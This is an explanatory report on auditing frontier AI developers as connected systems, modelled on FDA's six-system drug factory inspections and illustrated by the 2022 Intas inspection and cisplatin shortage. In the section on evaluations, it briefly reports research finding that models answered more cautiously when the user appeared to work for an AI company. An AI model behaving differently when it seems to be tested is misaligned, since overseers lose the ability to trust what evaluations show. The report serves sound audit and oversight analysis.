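# Auditing AI developers as connected systems: lessons from drug factory inspections

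## What an audit checks, and how controls differ from systems

An audit of an AI developer is an independent examination of how the company keeps its models safe and secure. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build general-purpose models at or near the leading edge of capability. An auditor can work from a list of safety measures and check whether the company has each one. Alternatively, the auditor can treat the company as a few connected systems and check whether each one does its job, because a problem in one may point to a problem in another. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use the second approach for drug manufacturers, whose operations they divide into six systems.

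The choice is pressing in December 2026 because six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external safety auditor by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An Illinois law will also require independent audits of large frontier developers from January 2028, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). No standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves, as Krywko noted in September in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. The first auditors will therefore probably have a good deal of freedom in deciding what to examine.

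### What an audit is

The usual vocabulary for audits comes from *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes voluntary standards for industry. The guidelines define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far it meets a set of criteria. The criteria are requirements that can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the company's own policies. The choice of criteria matters because a company can pass an audit against its own undemanding policy without being safe.

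The auditor draws findings from the evidence, which must be verifiable. Each finding records whether the company met a requirement. The auditor reaches a conclusion after considering all the findings together. Auditors have limited time, so they usually look at only a sample, and ISO says that how much confidence anyone can place in the conclusion depends on how well they choose the sample.

ISO also sorts audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, the company examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone else with an interest in the company examines it. Independent auditing organisations or governments carry out third-party audits, which include FDA inspections and the audits that Illinois will require. Internal audit matters for AI companies too, though Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observe in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit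 function* that people have given little thought to how these companies should organise it.

### Controls and systems

A control is a single measure meant to prevent or detect a failure. For example, a rule that two people must approve any copy of a model is a preventive control, while a log of who made copies is a detective control.

The US Government Accountability Office wrote *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, for federal agencies, but other organisations can adopt it. The Green Book distinguishes three kinds of fault in a control. A control has a design fault if it is missing, or if it would not achieve its purpose even when everyone followed it. It has an implementation fault if the design is sound but the organisation did not put it in place correctly. It has an operating fault if people do not apply it as designed, or if the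 person applying it lacks the authority or competence to make it work.

A system is a group of related operations, people, records and controls that does one job. Laboratory testing is a system in a drug firm. In an AI company the testing of models would be one, and it would take in the staff who write the tests, the computers that run them, the rules about when to run them, the stored results, and the route by which a result reaches whoever decides on a release. (An "AI system" is something else, a product such as a chatbot.)

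A system can fail even when each of its controls looks sound, because the controls have to work together. GAO accounts for this when it evaluates an organisation's internal control. The Green Book has seventeen principles under five components, which range from risk assessment to internal communication. If a principle fails, its component fails. If a component fails, or the five do not operate together, GAO treats the whole system of internal control as ineffective, so an agency that satisfies sixteen principles gets the same verdict as one that satisfies none. Deciding whether a principle has failed still takes judgement, and GAO promises only reasonable assurance even when everything passes, since managers can override controls and staff can collude.

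A checklist audit checks controls one by one and counts how many are in place. In a systems audit, the auditor judges whether each system works and uses the findings from one to decide where else to look. Real audits often mix the two. Ward (2025), in *Strengths and weaknesses of the checklist approach to auditing*, distinguishes lists of yes-or-no questions, which suit the inspection of a single task, from broader lists that invite follow-up questions and leave room for judgement. Here, "checklist audit" means one that relies on yes-or-no questions.

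### A test that nobody could act on

An invented example shows how the two approaches differ. A company has a written rule that it will not release a model until its testing team has measured how well the model can break into computer networks. The team runs the test two weeks before launch and gets a worrying result. The head of testing describes the result in a report, signs it and files it on time, but has no power to delay the launch. The executive who can delay it receives a weekly summary, where the line about the test reads "pre-release testing: complete". The company releases the model on the planned day.

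Now an auditor visits with a checklist and asks whether the company requires a test before release, whether the team ran it on the version that went on sale and finished before the launch, and whether the responsible person signed the report and the report is on file. The truthful answer to each question is yes, so the company gets full marks even though it sold a model that its own staff had reason to think was dangerous.

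In GAO's terms, whether the fault lies in the control's design or its operation depends on how the control is defined. If the control is "run the test and sign the report", staff carried it out perfectly, and the design was at fault because nothing tied the result to the decision. If the signature was supposed to approve release, the operation was at fault because the signer lacked the authority to give that approval. Either way, the auditor will find the fault only by tracing what happened to the result after the report was signed.

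The checklist was partly at fault. A sixth question (could the signer have stopped the launch?) might have caught the problem, and good checklists do grow in this way. But someone has to think of the question first, and Ward lists as a weakness of checklists that auditors find it harder to spot a risk that is not on the list. The answer could also mislead. If company policy allows the head of testing to object to a launch, the auditor can tick the box even if no objection has ever delayed one. An auditor who examines the testing system would pick a bad result and trace who read it, when, and what they did next. On learning that the executive saw only one line, the auditor would also have a reason to check how the security team's findings reach that executive.

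A narrow scope can undermine an audit as much as a badly chosen list can. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology judged in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour.

### What checklists do well

Checklists have large advantages all the same, and a systems audit gives some of them up.

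Ward points out that a ready-made checklist cuts preparation time, that direct questions are quick to ask and answer, and that an auditor who does not know a process can still audit it competently with a good list. The last point matters a lot in AI, where qualified people are scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for each role on the development team.

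They also make companies comparable. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These documents set out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. METR recorded which of nine elements each framework contained. Eleven of the twelve covered the theft of models, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. METR's table makes it easier to see than twelve separate essays would that, as of December 2025, Cohere's was the only framework with neither kind of halting condition.

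A yes-or-no checklist leaves little room for interpretation, so a friendly auditor can't easily be lenient. ISO wants auditors who work separately to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, and a checklist is probably the simplest way to achieve this. Judging a whole system takes discretion, which long contact with staff can bias. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors alongside a company's employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

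A checklist also lets the firm know what the auditor will check. According to *ISO 9001:2000 Audit Procedures*, a handbook for quality auditors, an auditor can hand over the checklist before the visit. The firm can then fix problems beforehand, which may be all the auditor wanted, and it can contest a finding by pointing to the relevant checklist question. A verdict that "the testing system does not work" is harder to prepare for or appeal.

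METR's comparison also shows the limit of counting. All twelve frameworks have the element METR calls accountability, but METR defined it as *intentions* to set up internal and external oversight, so its presence shows only that a company has written down an intention. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which scores AI companies on their safety practices, found that newer frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack clear decision authority, the same problem the head of testing had in the invented example.

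### The work of an AI developer

An AI developer's product is a model, which is in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. To make one, staff first gather enormous quantities of text, computer code and images, and filter some of it out, perhaps because the quality is poor or because it would teach the model something dangerous. Training is the long computation that adjusts the weights until the model responds well. Later rounds teach it to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. An auditor could ask for records of what went into a training run, which filters staff applied, and who approved changes along the way.

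An evaluation tests what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Some evaluations resemble exams with known answers, while others are experiments. METR describes "uplift trials" in which Anthropic studied how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, helped novices with work relevant to biological weapons. An evaluation can mislead even when staff follow the procedure correctly. Testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do, a problem that only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison addressed. The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, kept the tasks the same but varied the user's identity, and found that answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average.

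Security mostly means protecting the weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. Release covers who gets access to a model and the safeguards around its use, such as filters that block dangerous requests. With a major release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on that model that describes the evaluations staff ran, the results and the safeguards. An auditor can compare the system card with the safety framework to see whether the company did for this model what it had promised to do for all its models. Staff often use a model inside the company before the public can, and it can do harm there too. This is one reason *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for auditing internal use as well as released products.

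After release, some staff monitor for misuse and for behaviour that the evaluations missed. When there is an incident, someone has to record it, find the cause, fix it and tell the people affected. Ideally the testing team also hears about it and writes a new test. An auditor could take a few past incidents and check which of these steps were completed for each.

Decisions connect all of these activities. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR examined, has two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must have them during development. On paper, one evaluation result can delay a launch, and a worse one can change how staff build the model. Whether that happens in practice depends on factors that no single team's records contain, such as whether the result reached the people with authority in time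 and what they would have lost by saying no.

ISO advises audit planners to pay particular attention to where important decisions are made. In an AI company, that probably means interviews. An auditor might well need the weights, internal evaluations, transcripts of staff attempts to make the model misbehave, and incident reports. But Chiodo told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily," and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

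## How the US drug regulator inspects a factory as six systems

A drug factory keeps more records of its ingredients, machines, batches and tests than FDA inspectors can read during a visit. Inspectors therefore examine only some of the six systems on each visit, always including the quality system, and FDA uses the results to judge the whole firm.

FDA's instructions to inspectors are in Compliance Program 7356.002. The law firm Covington says compliance programs guide inspection staff on which topics to cover, what to ask and how to document what they observe (*FDA Introduces Focus on Quality Maturity Metrics in Preapproval and Surveillance Inspections*, 2022). Inspectors compare the factory with current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the legally binding US rules for making drugs. The program mainly concerns routine inspections, but FDA also inspects for cause, for example after a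 recall or to check that a firm has corrected earlier violations.

### How the program has changed since 2002

FDA had a practical reason for looking at systems. In *Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (2002), the agency said it lacked the resources to audit every aspect of CGMP in every factory on every visit. At the time, it had to inspect each domestic factory every two years but had no comparable duty for foreign ones. According to FDA's *Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (2017), the next version available, a 2012 law replaced the two-year rule with a requirement to choose factories by risk, both at home and abroad.

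FDA replaced the 2017 version on 17 October 2022. *FDA addresses alternative inspection tools, expectations for nitrosamine assessments in updated CPGs* (Eglovitch, 2022) reported that the revision added international guidelines on managing quality and risk, a section on nitrosamine impurities, and alternatives to in-person visits. FDA also invited inspectors to record "mature quality practices" that go beyond what CGMP requires. Covington noted that some stakeholders worried inspectors would start to treat a lack of maturity as a violation.

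The basic method still seems to be in use, though some details may have changed since 2017. Pitts, an FDA drug expert, described the same six systems in *Understanding FDA Inspections and Data* (September 2023) and said that inspectors always assess the quality system. FDA (2026) still refers staff to 7356.002 in its June instructions for inspections before a drug's approval.

### The six systems

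In 2017, FDA divided a factory into the following systems and listed findings that could show that each had failed.

| System | What it covers | One sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | The quality unit's reviews and approvals, including changes, batch release and the evaluation of defects | Repeated failure to investigate discrepancies and complaints |
| Facilities and equipment | Buildings, maintenance, cleaning, calibration, and utilities such as ventilation | Repeated failure to show that cleaning works on equipment that several products share |
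| Materials | Ingredients, containers, finished stock, storage and distribution | Release of materials that do not meet their specifications |
| Production | Mixing batches, making tablets and other forms, and sampling during manufacture | Repeatedly incomplete or missing batch records |
| Packaging and labeling | Packaging operations and the storage, issue and examination of labels | Controls so weak that a drug could get the wrong label |
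| Laboratory control | Test methods, testing, and studies of how well drugs keep over time | Repeated failure to keep raw data |

FDA grouped whole subchapters of the CGMP regulations into a "rational set" of six systems, so the number apparently reflects how the regulations are organised more than research into how factories fail. The agency allowed for changing the definitions as it gained experience, but it used the same six systems in 2002, 2017 and 2023.

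Water that goes into a drug belongs to the materials system, while water and steam that only serve the building or equipment belong to the facilities and equipment system. Inspectors judge people's training and qualifications as part of whichever system they work in. If a firm contracts out testing, inspectors who visit the contractor examine both its laboratory work and its quality system.

Inspectors assess whether the firm is in a state of control. FDA defines this as a condition in which the firm's practices comply with CGMP and give adequate assurance of its drugs' quality, strength, identity and purity. A system is out of control if FDA cannot get adequate assurance about the products that come out of it, even if no one has found a defective one.

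### Full and abbreviated inspections

A full inspection normally covers at least four systems, and an abbreviated inspection at least two. Both must include the quality system. FDA's regional office chooses the others based on what the factory does, which systems inspectors covered last time, and how well the firm has complied in the past.

FDA uses the full inspection for newly registered factories, for firms that repeatedly go in and out of compliance, and after important changes, such as a new technology that requires new expertise. The abbreviated inspection is for firms with a satisfactory record, no significant recalls, and little change in what they make. Before a routine visit, headquarters staff compile a file on the factory that includes past inspections, recalls, shortages, customer complaints, and foreign regulators' findings.

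Managers are supposed to rotate the optional systems from one abbreviated inspection to the next. Every visit covers the quality system, so at the minimum of two systems per visit, inspectors would need five visits to see all six. On the old two-year cycle, the fifth visit would have come eight years after the first. FDA probably did not intend such long gaps in 2002, since it suggested a full inspection at perhaps every third or fourth cycle.

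The minimum numbers matter less for a small firm. A contract laboratory may have only two of the six systems, and inspecting both then counts as a full inspection.

### Why inspectors always examine the quality system

FDA's *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006) gives the clearest account of the reasoning behind the six-system model. FDA wrote it as non-binding advice for manufacturers on running a modern quality system, not as a manual for inspectors, but it includes a diagram of the model. Five overlapping circles represent the manufacturing systems, and a larger shape around them represents the quality system. The five systems depend on each other and work within the quality system, which FDA calls their foundation. *The Pharmaceutical Quality System (PQS)*, by an FDA adviser (Iser, 2015), calls the quality system "the key system evaluated during FDA inspection".

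The quality system centres on the quality unit, the part of the firm with authority to approve or reject procedures, materials and batches. It also reviews production records and investigates unexplained discrepancies. FDA expects the unit to stay independent of the people who develop and make the drugs. In very limited circumstances one person can do both production and quality work, and FDA then recommends that another qualified person periodically review the quality work.

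Even with an independent quality unit, production staff are responsible for building quality into the product every day, and the quality unit should not take over their work. The quality system's manager needs the authority to detect problems and put solutions in place, so firms usually give the job to a senior manager. The head of testing in the invented AI company had no such authority.

Inspectors review the quality system in two phases. They first check whether the quality unit has reviewed and approved all production and quality procedures, and whether those procedures are adequate for their purpose. They then study the firm's data for quality problems that may lead them to examine other systems. The data include complaints, rejected batches, returned drugs, failed tests of how well drugs keep, and records of reprocessing.

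Suppose the firm's own studies show that a drug loses strength before its expiry date. The cause could be a poor ingredient, a badly run process, a container that lets in moisture, or a faulty laboratory test. An inspector who had planned to cover only the quality system and packaging would also have grounds to inspect materials, production and the laboratory. The first phase alone would probably have missed the problem, since the firm might have approved every procedure correctly.

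The second phase is only as reliable as the firm's records. If staff don't log complaints, inspectors will see fewer problems in the complaint file than there really are. According to the 2006 guidance, FDA's policy is also to refrain from reviewing or copying the reports of a firm's internal audits, even though these could be very informative. This is probably because firms would audit themselves less candidly if FDA read the results.

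Once inspectors have chosen a system, they work through a checklist of areas. The 2017 version of the program lists twelve areas for the quality system and nineteen for laboratory control, ranging from laboratory staffing to whether summaries match the raw data. Inspectors should cover every area but can vary the depth according to what they find. Where possible, they should also watch whether staff follow the written procedures.

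### What a finding implies about the rest of the firm

The program contains three rules for drawing wider conclusions from a limited inspection. FDA doesn't name them and they are easy to confuse, so we call them the generalisation rule, the follow-up rule and the verdict rule.

FDA has inspectors treat their findings about a system as valid for all the products that use it. It sorts drugs into "profile classes" according to how firms make them. Inspectors look at a few products, then extend their findings to the classes those products represent, and then to the firm. In FDA's example, the materials system, a firm should receive, sample, test and accept ingredients in the same way whatever it is making, so inspectors need not check the system again for every class.

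The rule relies on an expectation about how firms work, and it can fail when a product needs something unusual, such as specially prepared water for injection. FDA lets the lead inspector decide whether to cover such features. To reduce the risk of choosing a sample that makes the factory look better than it is, inspectors should first consider difficult products, such as low-dose drugs and those for which a small change in dose can have a large effect.

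Under the follow-up rule, a deficiency in one system gives inspectors a reason to examine others. FDA says the areas on its lists "may indicate deficiencies not only in this system but also in other systems" and would then warrant wider coverage. The other systems may still be sound. An inspector who finds missing laboratory data, for example, may then check production and find its records complete. The program contains no estimate of how often problems occur together.

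FDA lets inspectors trace particular items into another system to document a finding fully. They do not have to cover that whole system, and the tracing does not count as complete coverage of it.

Under FDA's rule, "A firm is out of control if any one system is out of control." GAO similarly treats an organisation's internal control as ineffective if one component fails. The argument for FDA's rule is that a drug depends on every system on its way to the patient. A well-made tablet can still kill someone if its bottle has the wrong label. FDA can therefore find a firm out of control without believing that anything else in the factory has gone wrong.

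A hypothetical case shows how the rules differ. Inspectors examine the quality system, production and the laboratory at a firm that makes thirty drugs. They check test records for four of the drugs and find that laboratory staff have been deleting failing results.

- By the generalisation rule, the finding about the laboratory applies to all thirty drugs if the laboratory tests them all in the same way.
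- By the follow-up rule, the inspectors have a reason to check whether staff elsewhere also alter records, including in materials and packaging, which they had not planned to visit.
- By the verdict rule, the firm is out of control if the laboratory is, even if production is in excellent order.

Under FDA's rules, a failing result is much better supported than a passing one. FDA needs evidence about only one system to find a firm out of control. Finding a firm in control would ideally take evidence about all six, but FDA accepts an inspection of two as the basis for an overall decision, so a firm can pass while four of its systems go unexamined on that visit. FDA relies on rotation, past inspections and the quality system's own data to cover those four, and these could all miss a recent failure in, say, packaging.

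FDA has also changed what it tells inspectors to do after they find something serious. In 2002, inspectors who found objectionable conditions during a full inspection could switch to an abbreviated one, provided they had completed at least two systems. FDA did not explain why, but the policy makes sense under the verdict rule, because inspectors already had enough to find the firm out of control and could spend the remaining days at another factory. The wider search for problems came later. The firm's plan for corrections had to address all of its operations, and FDA preferred to do a full inspection when it returned.

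By 2017 FDA had reversed the instruction, and serious findings could turn an abbreviated inspection into a full one if the regional office agreed. This takes more inspection time, but FDA learns sooner how far the problems extend. The change gives more weight to the follow-up rule. It also seems right for a regulator that wants the firm to fix everything at once, because an inspector who stops at the first failed system leaves the remaining problems to be found by a firm that has just shown it can't be relied on.

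### How FDA decides that a system has failed

Not every mistake puts a system out of control, or the verdict rule would be absurd. FDA considers how serious the deficiencies are and how often they occur. Many of its examples of a failed system begin with the phrase "pattern of failure".

The 2017 version lists five such patterns for the quality system. The first four are repeated failures by the quality unit to review or approve procedures, to make sure that staff document their work, to review the documents, and to investigate and resolve discrepancies and complaints. The fifth is repeated failure to assess the other systems for compliance with CGMP and the firm's own procedures.

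That last test gives FDA a legitimate way to connect a fault in one system with a fault in another. If laboratory staff have deleted results for three years, the inspector can ask what the quality unit did to check the laboratory during that time. If it did nothing, that is a separate deficiency in the quality system, supported by its own evidence rather than inferred from the laboratory's failure. If the unit had found the deletions and was already dealing with them, that would count in its favor.

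FDA's lists for all five manufacturing systems include a pattern of failing to document the investigation of discrepancies and a pattern of failing to control changes to equipment, materials, production, packaging or laboratory work. A firm that changes a process without checking the effects may have made its earlier evidence of quality worthless, and it won't find out if it doesn't investigate odd results.

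Some problems can be enough to fail a system without a pattern. These include contamination with filth or toxic chemicals, the release of materials that do not meet specifications, and the lack of any validation that a production process works. FDA also does not say how many repetitions make a pattern. Inspectors therefore have considerable discretion where the verdict rule has its greatest effect, and two of them might reasonably disagree about whether four missing batch records show a failed system or a temporary lapse.

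### From written observations to a warning letter

At the end of an inspection, inspectors list any significant observations on Form FDA 483, grouped by system with the most important first. Each observation must relate to a legal requirement, because a firm that departs from a guidance document has not necessarily broken the law. Inspectors cannot call something "inadequate" without explaining why and how.

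The form is only a step towards a decision. In *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance*, FDA explains that it is not a final determination that the firm has violated CGMP and that the firm generally has 15 business days to reply. FDA published draft guidance on how to write these replies on 9 March 2026, according to the law firm Akin, in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for Responses to Form 483 Drug CGMP Inspections* (2026). FDA then considers the reply together with the inspectors' full report, the evidence and the risk to patients, and puts the inspection in one of three classes:

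- "No action indicated" is for a factory in an acceptable state of compliance.
- "Voluntary action indicated" is for a factory with objectionable practices that FDA trusts the firm to correct by itself.
- "Official action indicated" is for a factory in an unacceptable state.

If the report documents that even one system is out of control, the inspection should initially be placed in the third class. Under the 2017 version, the inspectors' office had 45 days to send its analysis to a headquarters office, which had another 45 to make the final classification. If the classification stood, FDA was to act within 90 days of its decision letter. A firm could therefore wait about six months between the end of the inspection and a warning letter. For critical conditions, such as an imminent danger to health, inspectors and headquarters could agree to end the inspection early and act at once.

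FDA sends a warning letter to tell a firm that it has violated federal law and to urge it to devote enough resources to correcting the violations. When the letter follows a routine inspection, FDA normally also marks all of the factory's profile classes as unacceptable. These marks follow from the verdict rule and record only the factory's standing, so they don't mean that FDA found every drug defective.

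The classification can affect a firm's business even before FDA sends any letter. FDA may withhold approval of new drug applications that list the factory, and it generally changes the classification only after another visit confirms that the corrections work. It can also stop imports or ask the Justice Department to take the firm to court. When choosing among these actions, it weighs medical need and the risk of shortages, a problem that became acute after it inspected the Indian manufacturer Intas in 2022. Few firms face these actions, as FDA reports that more than 90% of inspections find acceptable compliance.

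### Why good samples do not clear a firm

When a firm's drugs fail testing, FDA treats the results as strong evidence against the firm, but it can still act if the drugs pass. It can also act without testing any drugs, provided that inspectors have documented the factory's deficiencies well.

US law requires firms to make drugs under current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), so a firm that makes a drug in conditions that don't meet it breaks the law even if the drug has no chemical defects.

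Tests on a sample can also miss faults by chance. If one tablet in a hundred is faulty and a laboratory tests twenty at random, it will find no faulty tablets about 82% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times). Larger samples help, but they describe only the batches they come from, and a factory with poor cleaning might contaminate the next batch. The 2006 guidance states that "testing alone cannot be relied on to ensure product quality." Firms have to build quality in by controlling the ingredients, the equipment and the process.

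FDA has some safeguards against punishing a firm over paperwork when its drugs harm nobody. It gives lower priority to products such as calamine lotion, where many deviations matter less to health. In its newer instructions for drug ingredients, FDA also tells staff who recommend action to show how the deficiencies have affected quality or could affect it. Because possible effects count, FDA can still act before there is any harm, which is much of the point of inspecting factories.

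### The 2025 program for active ingredients

FDA inspects the makers of active ingredients, the substances that give drugs their medical effect, under a separate program. It adopted a systems approach for that program in *Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient (API) Process Inspection* (2006). The latest revision, *Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Process Inspection* (2025), took effect in September 2025 and is the best guide to the agency's current thinking. It keeps the six systems and the two-phase quality review. In 2026, however, FDA moved its medical device inspections from a subsystem-based approach towards a risk-based one.

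FDA has qualified its rule for judging a firm. A firm now falls short if any system is "significantly noncompliant" to the point where FDA cannot be adequately sure of the ingredient's quality, identity and purity. This may change little in practice, since FDA already considered how serious the problems were when deciding whether a system had failed, but an inspector now has to consider seriousness as part of the rule itself.

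FDA also limits the generalisation rule. If a deficiency does not extend to every profile class, the unaffected classes can remain acceptable. But in the same program FDA warns that the failure of a system "puts all of the manufacturer's APIs at risk", and a warning letter still normally makes every class unacceptable. These positions are consistent if the exception covers local faults, such as a problem with one fermentation process, and the warning covers the collapse of a whole system. FDA does not say exactly how to distinguish the two.

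Abbreviated inspections now cover two or three systems, and to qualify for one, a firm now needs a strong program for managing risk as well as a good record. Inspectors of the quality system look more closely at management than they did under the 2017 program for finished drugs. They check whether the quality unit has enough staff, whether managers use statistics to spot trends, and whether significant problems reach senior executives.

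The largest addition concerns the integrity of records. FDA lists altered raw data, backdated or invented results, and "testing into compliance", which in practice means repeating a test until it passes. It also objects to computer systems that let staff delete raw data or that have the log of changes switched off, even if nobody has tampered with the data. The program lists seventeen deficiencies as grounds for official action. FDA assigns most of them to one or two named systems and only two to all six: failing to ensure the integrity of data, and having no formal process for controlling changes.

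## Intas 2022: a failed quality unit and a drug shortage

Intas Pharmaceuticals, an Indian company, made more than half of the US supply of the generic chemotherapy drugs cisplatin and carboplatin at a plant in Sanand, near Ahmedabad. Allen (2023), in *Drugmakers are abandoning cheap generics*, reported that doctors use the two drugs for as many as 500,000 new cancer cases a year. Three FDA inspectors visited the plant from 22 November to 2 December 2022 and found evidence that staff were destroying records and that the quality unit was not stopping them. Intas halted production in December, and US cancer centres ran short of both drugs.

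### What the inspectors found

The Form 483 that FDA (2022) issued on the last day of the inspection lists eleven observations over 36 pages. The third describes "a cascade of failure in your Quality Unit's lack of oversight" of essential documents. On the first day, inspectors found original records that laboratory, production and engineering staff had torn up and thrown away. Some were in scrap areas inside the plant. Others were among hundreds of plastic bags on a truck about 150 metres away, waiting for clearance to leave the industrial zone.

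One laboratory employee said he tore up printouts when he heard that inspectors were heading for the room where he worked. He said he then poured acid over the pieces to destroy evidence that the test had given inconsistent results. An inspector later found the pieces in a bag hidden under a staircase. The laboratory's general manager said the smell came from acid that someone had spilled and wiped up with tissues. A colleague had reported the destruction to a senior manager the afternoon it happened, but the firm did not open an investigation until inspectors raised the matter on 28 November.

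Intas already knew it was losing records. It had logged five cases since August 2020, blamed each mainly on "personnel error", and taken no corrective action in four.

To check that sterile areas are clean, laboratory staff collect samples on plates and count the colonies of microbes that grow. Inspectors also saw more colonies than analysts had reported on plates that one analyst had counted and a second had checked. One plate from the cleanest area had visible growth despite an official count of zero. Analysts also adjusted the software that measures impurities. When inspectors had one set of data reprocessed consistently, a passing result became a failing one.

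The inspectors did not group their observations by system, so the grouping below is an interpretation, and some observations would fit in more than one row.

| System | Observations | Connection with the quality unit's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 3: destroyed records; 9: failing results set aside without a sound reason | These are the quality unit's own failures |
| Laboratory control | 1: undercounted colonies and missing data; 2: adjusted impurity results; 7: expiry dates extended without proper use of test results; 11: unproven test methods | Torn printouts and poor investigations led towards the laboratory, but the plates were separate evidence |
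| Production | 4: unrealistic trial runs of sterile filling; 6: inadequate validation of processes | Mostly independent, though a torn page showed that an officer had altered a date |
| Facilities and equipment | 5: gaps in monitoring the air around sterile filling; 10: weak controls on computers and machines | The air problem was independent, but quality records pointed to the computer problem |
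| Packaging and labeling | 8: a vial in the wrong carton, and no wider investigation | A customer complaint, which is part of the quality system's data, revealed it |
| Materials | None of its own, though 11 concerned tests of raw materials | None |

The quality unit's failure pointed to several others. Torn papers from engineering included unofficial notes on air pressure and humidity alarms, with comments that were missing from the official log. The unit's files also showed that between January 2020 and November 2022 the firm had closed 479 investigations of failing results and declared 264 of them (55%) invalid. A laboratory can have good reason to discard a result, such as an analyst's mistake, but in the cases inspectors describe, Intas relied on a passing retest without a sound explanation for the first result. It released some of the affected batches to the US market.

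The sterile filling problems would have existed even if everyone had kept perfect records. Manufacturers test a filling line with trial runs that include the interruptions operators cause in normal work. Intas chose which interruptions to include based on its earlier trials rather than on what had happened during commercial filling. Inspectors also watched videos of airflow tests and found places where nobody monitored the air while staff were working. An inspector who followed only leads from the quality unit could have missed these faults, which is a reason to inspect some systems directly even when the unit's data give no cause for concern.

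The computer controls show the connection most clearly. In 2018, Intas assessed 183 pieces of manufacturing equipment and found that 149 needed better access controls and 119 needed better logs of changes. Four years later, it could not document that it had made the improvements, and it had never done a similar assessment in the laboratory. The quality unit should have checked on this work, so the equipment fault was also direct evidence that the unit had failed.

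FDA issued *Warning Letter 320-23-20* (2023) on 28 July 2023, nearly eight months after the inspection. The quality unit's failure was now the first of five violations, and FDA listed the computer problems and the weak laboratory investigations under it. FDA concluded that Intas did not operate an effective quality system. It also noted that it had cited similar problems after earlier inspections, including one in May 2019, and that Intas had proposed specific remedies.

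FDA applied the follow-up rule to the whole company, telling Intas's executives to assess its manufacturing worldwide because the problem could extend beyond the plant. This turned out to be justified. FDA inspected a second Intas factory nearby in May 2023, and its letter that November again began with the quality unit. ProPublica reports that inspectors there found staff had "routinely manipulated" records to hide particles in drugs. Because both plants belonged to the same company, they provide little evidence of how often failures occur together in other firms.

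### The cisplatin shortage

Intas itself stopped production. Contract Pharma's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Receives Another Warning Letter from FDA* (2023) dates the halt to December 2022, and the Office of Senator Warnock's *Letter to Commissioner Califf re Chemotherapy Drug Shortage* (2023) says Intas "willingly" stopped making the cancer drugs cisplatin, carboplatin and methotrexate. FDA did not block imports from the plant until 1 June 2023.

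FDA announced the cisplatin shortage on 10 February 2023, ten weeks after the inspection ended. MDedge asked why the agency had waited, given Intas's share of the market. FDA replied that it lists a shortage only after confirming that supply is not meeting demand. By June 2023, 70% of cancer centres in one survey did not have enough cisplatin (Urology Times, 2024). Some hospitals reserved their stocks for patients already in treatment. Speculators profited as prices rose. A bottle of carboplatin that normally cost $30 sold for $185 in early May and $345 a week later, according to MDedge.

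In June, FDA allowed temporary imports of cisplatin from Qilu, a Chinese manufacturer whose product it had not yet approved. It also worked with five other manufacturers to increase output and helped another return to the market, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA's Efforts Result in Cisplatin Supply Exceeding Demand* (2024). Supply was close to its earlier level by September 2023, but FDA did not declare the shortage over until 27 June 2024.

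The episode is a hard test for the verdict rule, which is meant to protect patients. A patient who can't get cisplatin may be worse off than one who gets a sound vial from a badly run factory. Under the rule, one failed system is enough to condemn the whole plant, regardless of what patients will use instead.

The rule was probably only partly to blame for this shortage. Intas closed the plant before FDA had sent a warning letter or banned imports, though the company may have expected both. A narrower rule might still have covered the cancer drugs. They are injectables, so faults in sterile filling and monitoring matter a great deal. FDA's letter names carboplatin as a product for which an analyst undercounted microbes by recording two merged colonies as one. The laboratory's own instrument later identified the colonies as different species. FDA blacked out most product names in the public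 version of the form, so it is hard to tell how far the other faults affected cisplatin.

The more basic problem was that the country depended on one plant for more than half of its cisplatin, an essential drug. Cisplatin cost only about $15 a unit, according to Axios' *Cancer drug shortages highlight supply chain vulnerabilities* (2023), so other companies had little reason to keep spare capacity. Any long closure, whether from an inspection or a fire, would have caused trouble.

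### Separating the finding from the remedy

A regulator can reply that the verdict rule determines what it finds, and that what it does next is a separate decision. How badly patients need a factory's drugs affects whether to block them, but not whether the factory gives adequate assurance of quality. If FDA had called the Sanand plant acceptable to keep it open, it would have had no basis for demanding extra tests, and Intas would have had less reason to make repairs.

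FDA did separate the two. It classed the inspection as "Official Action Indicated", its most serious category, according to RegDataLab's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited*, and it banned imports from the plant. But it let Intas keep exporting cisplatin and several other drugs that patients needed, PharmTech's *Drug Shortages Continue to Plague FDA and Manufacturers* reported. That permission was of limited use while the plant was idle. In mid-June, Intas's US subsidiary still had no date for restarting production, and FDA can't force a company to make a drug.

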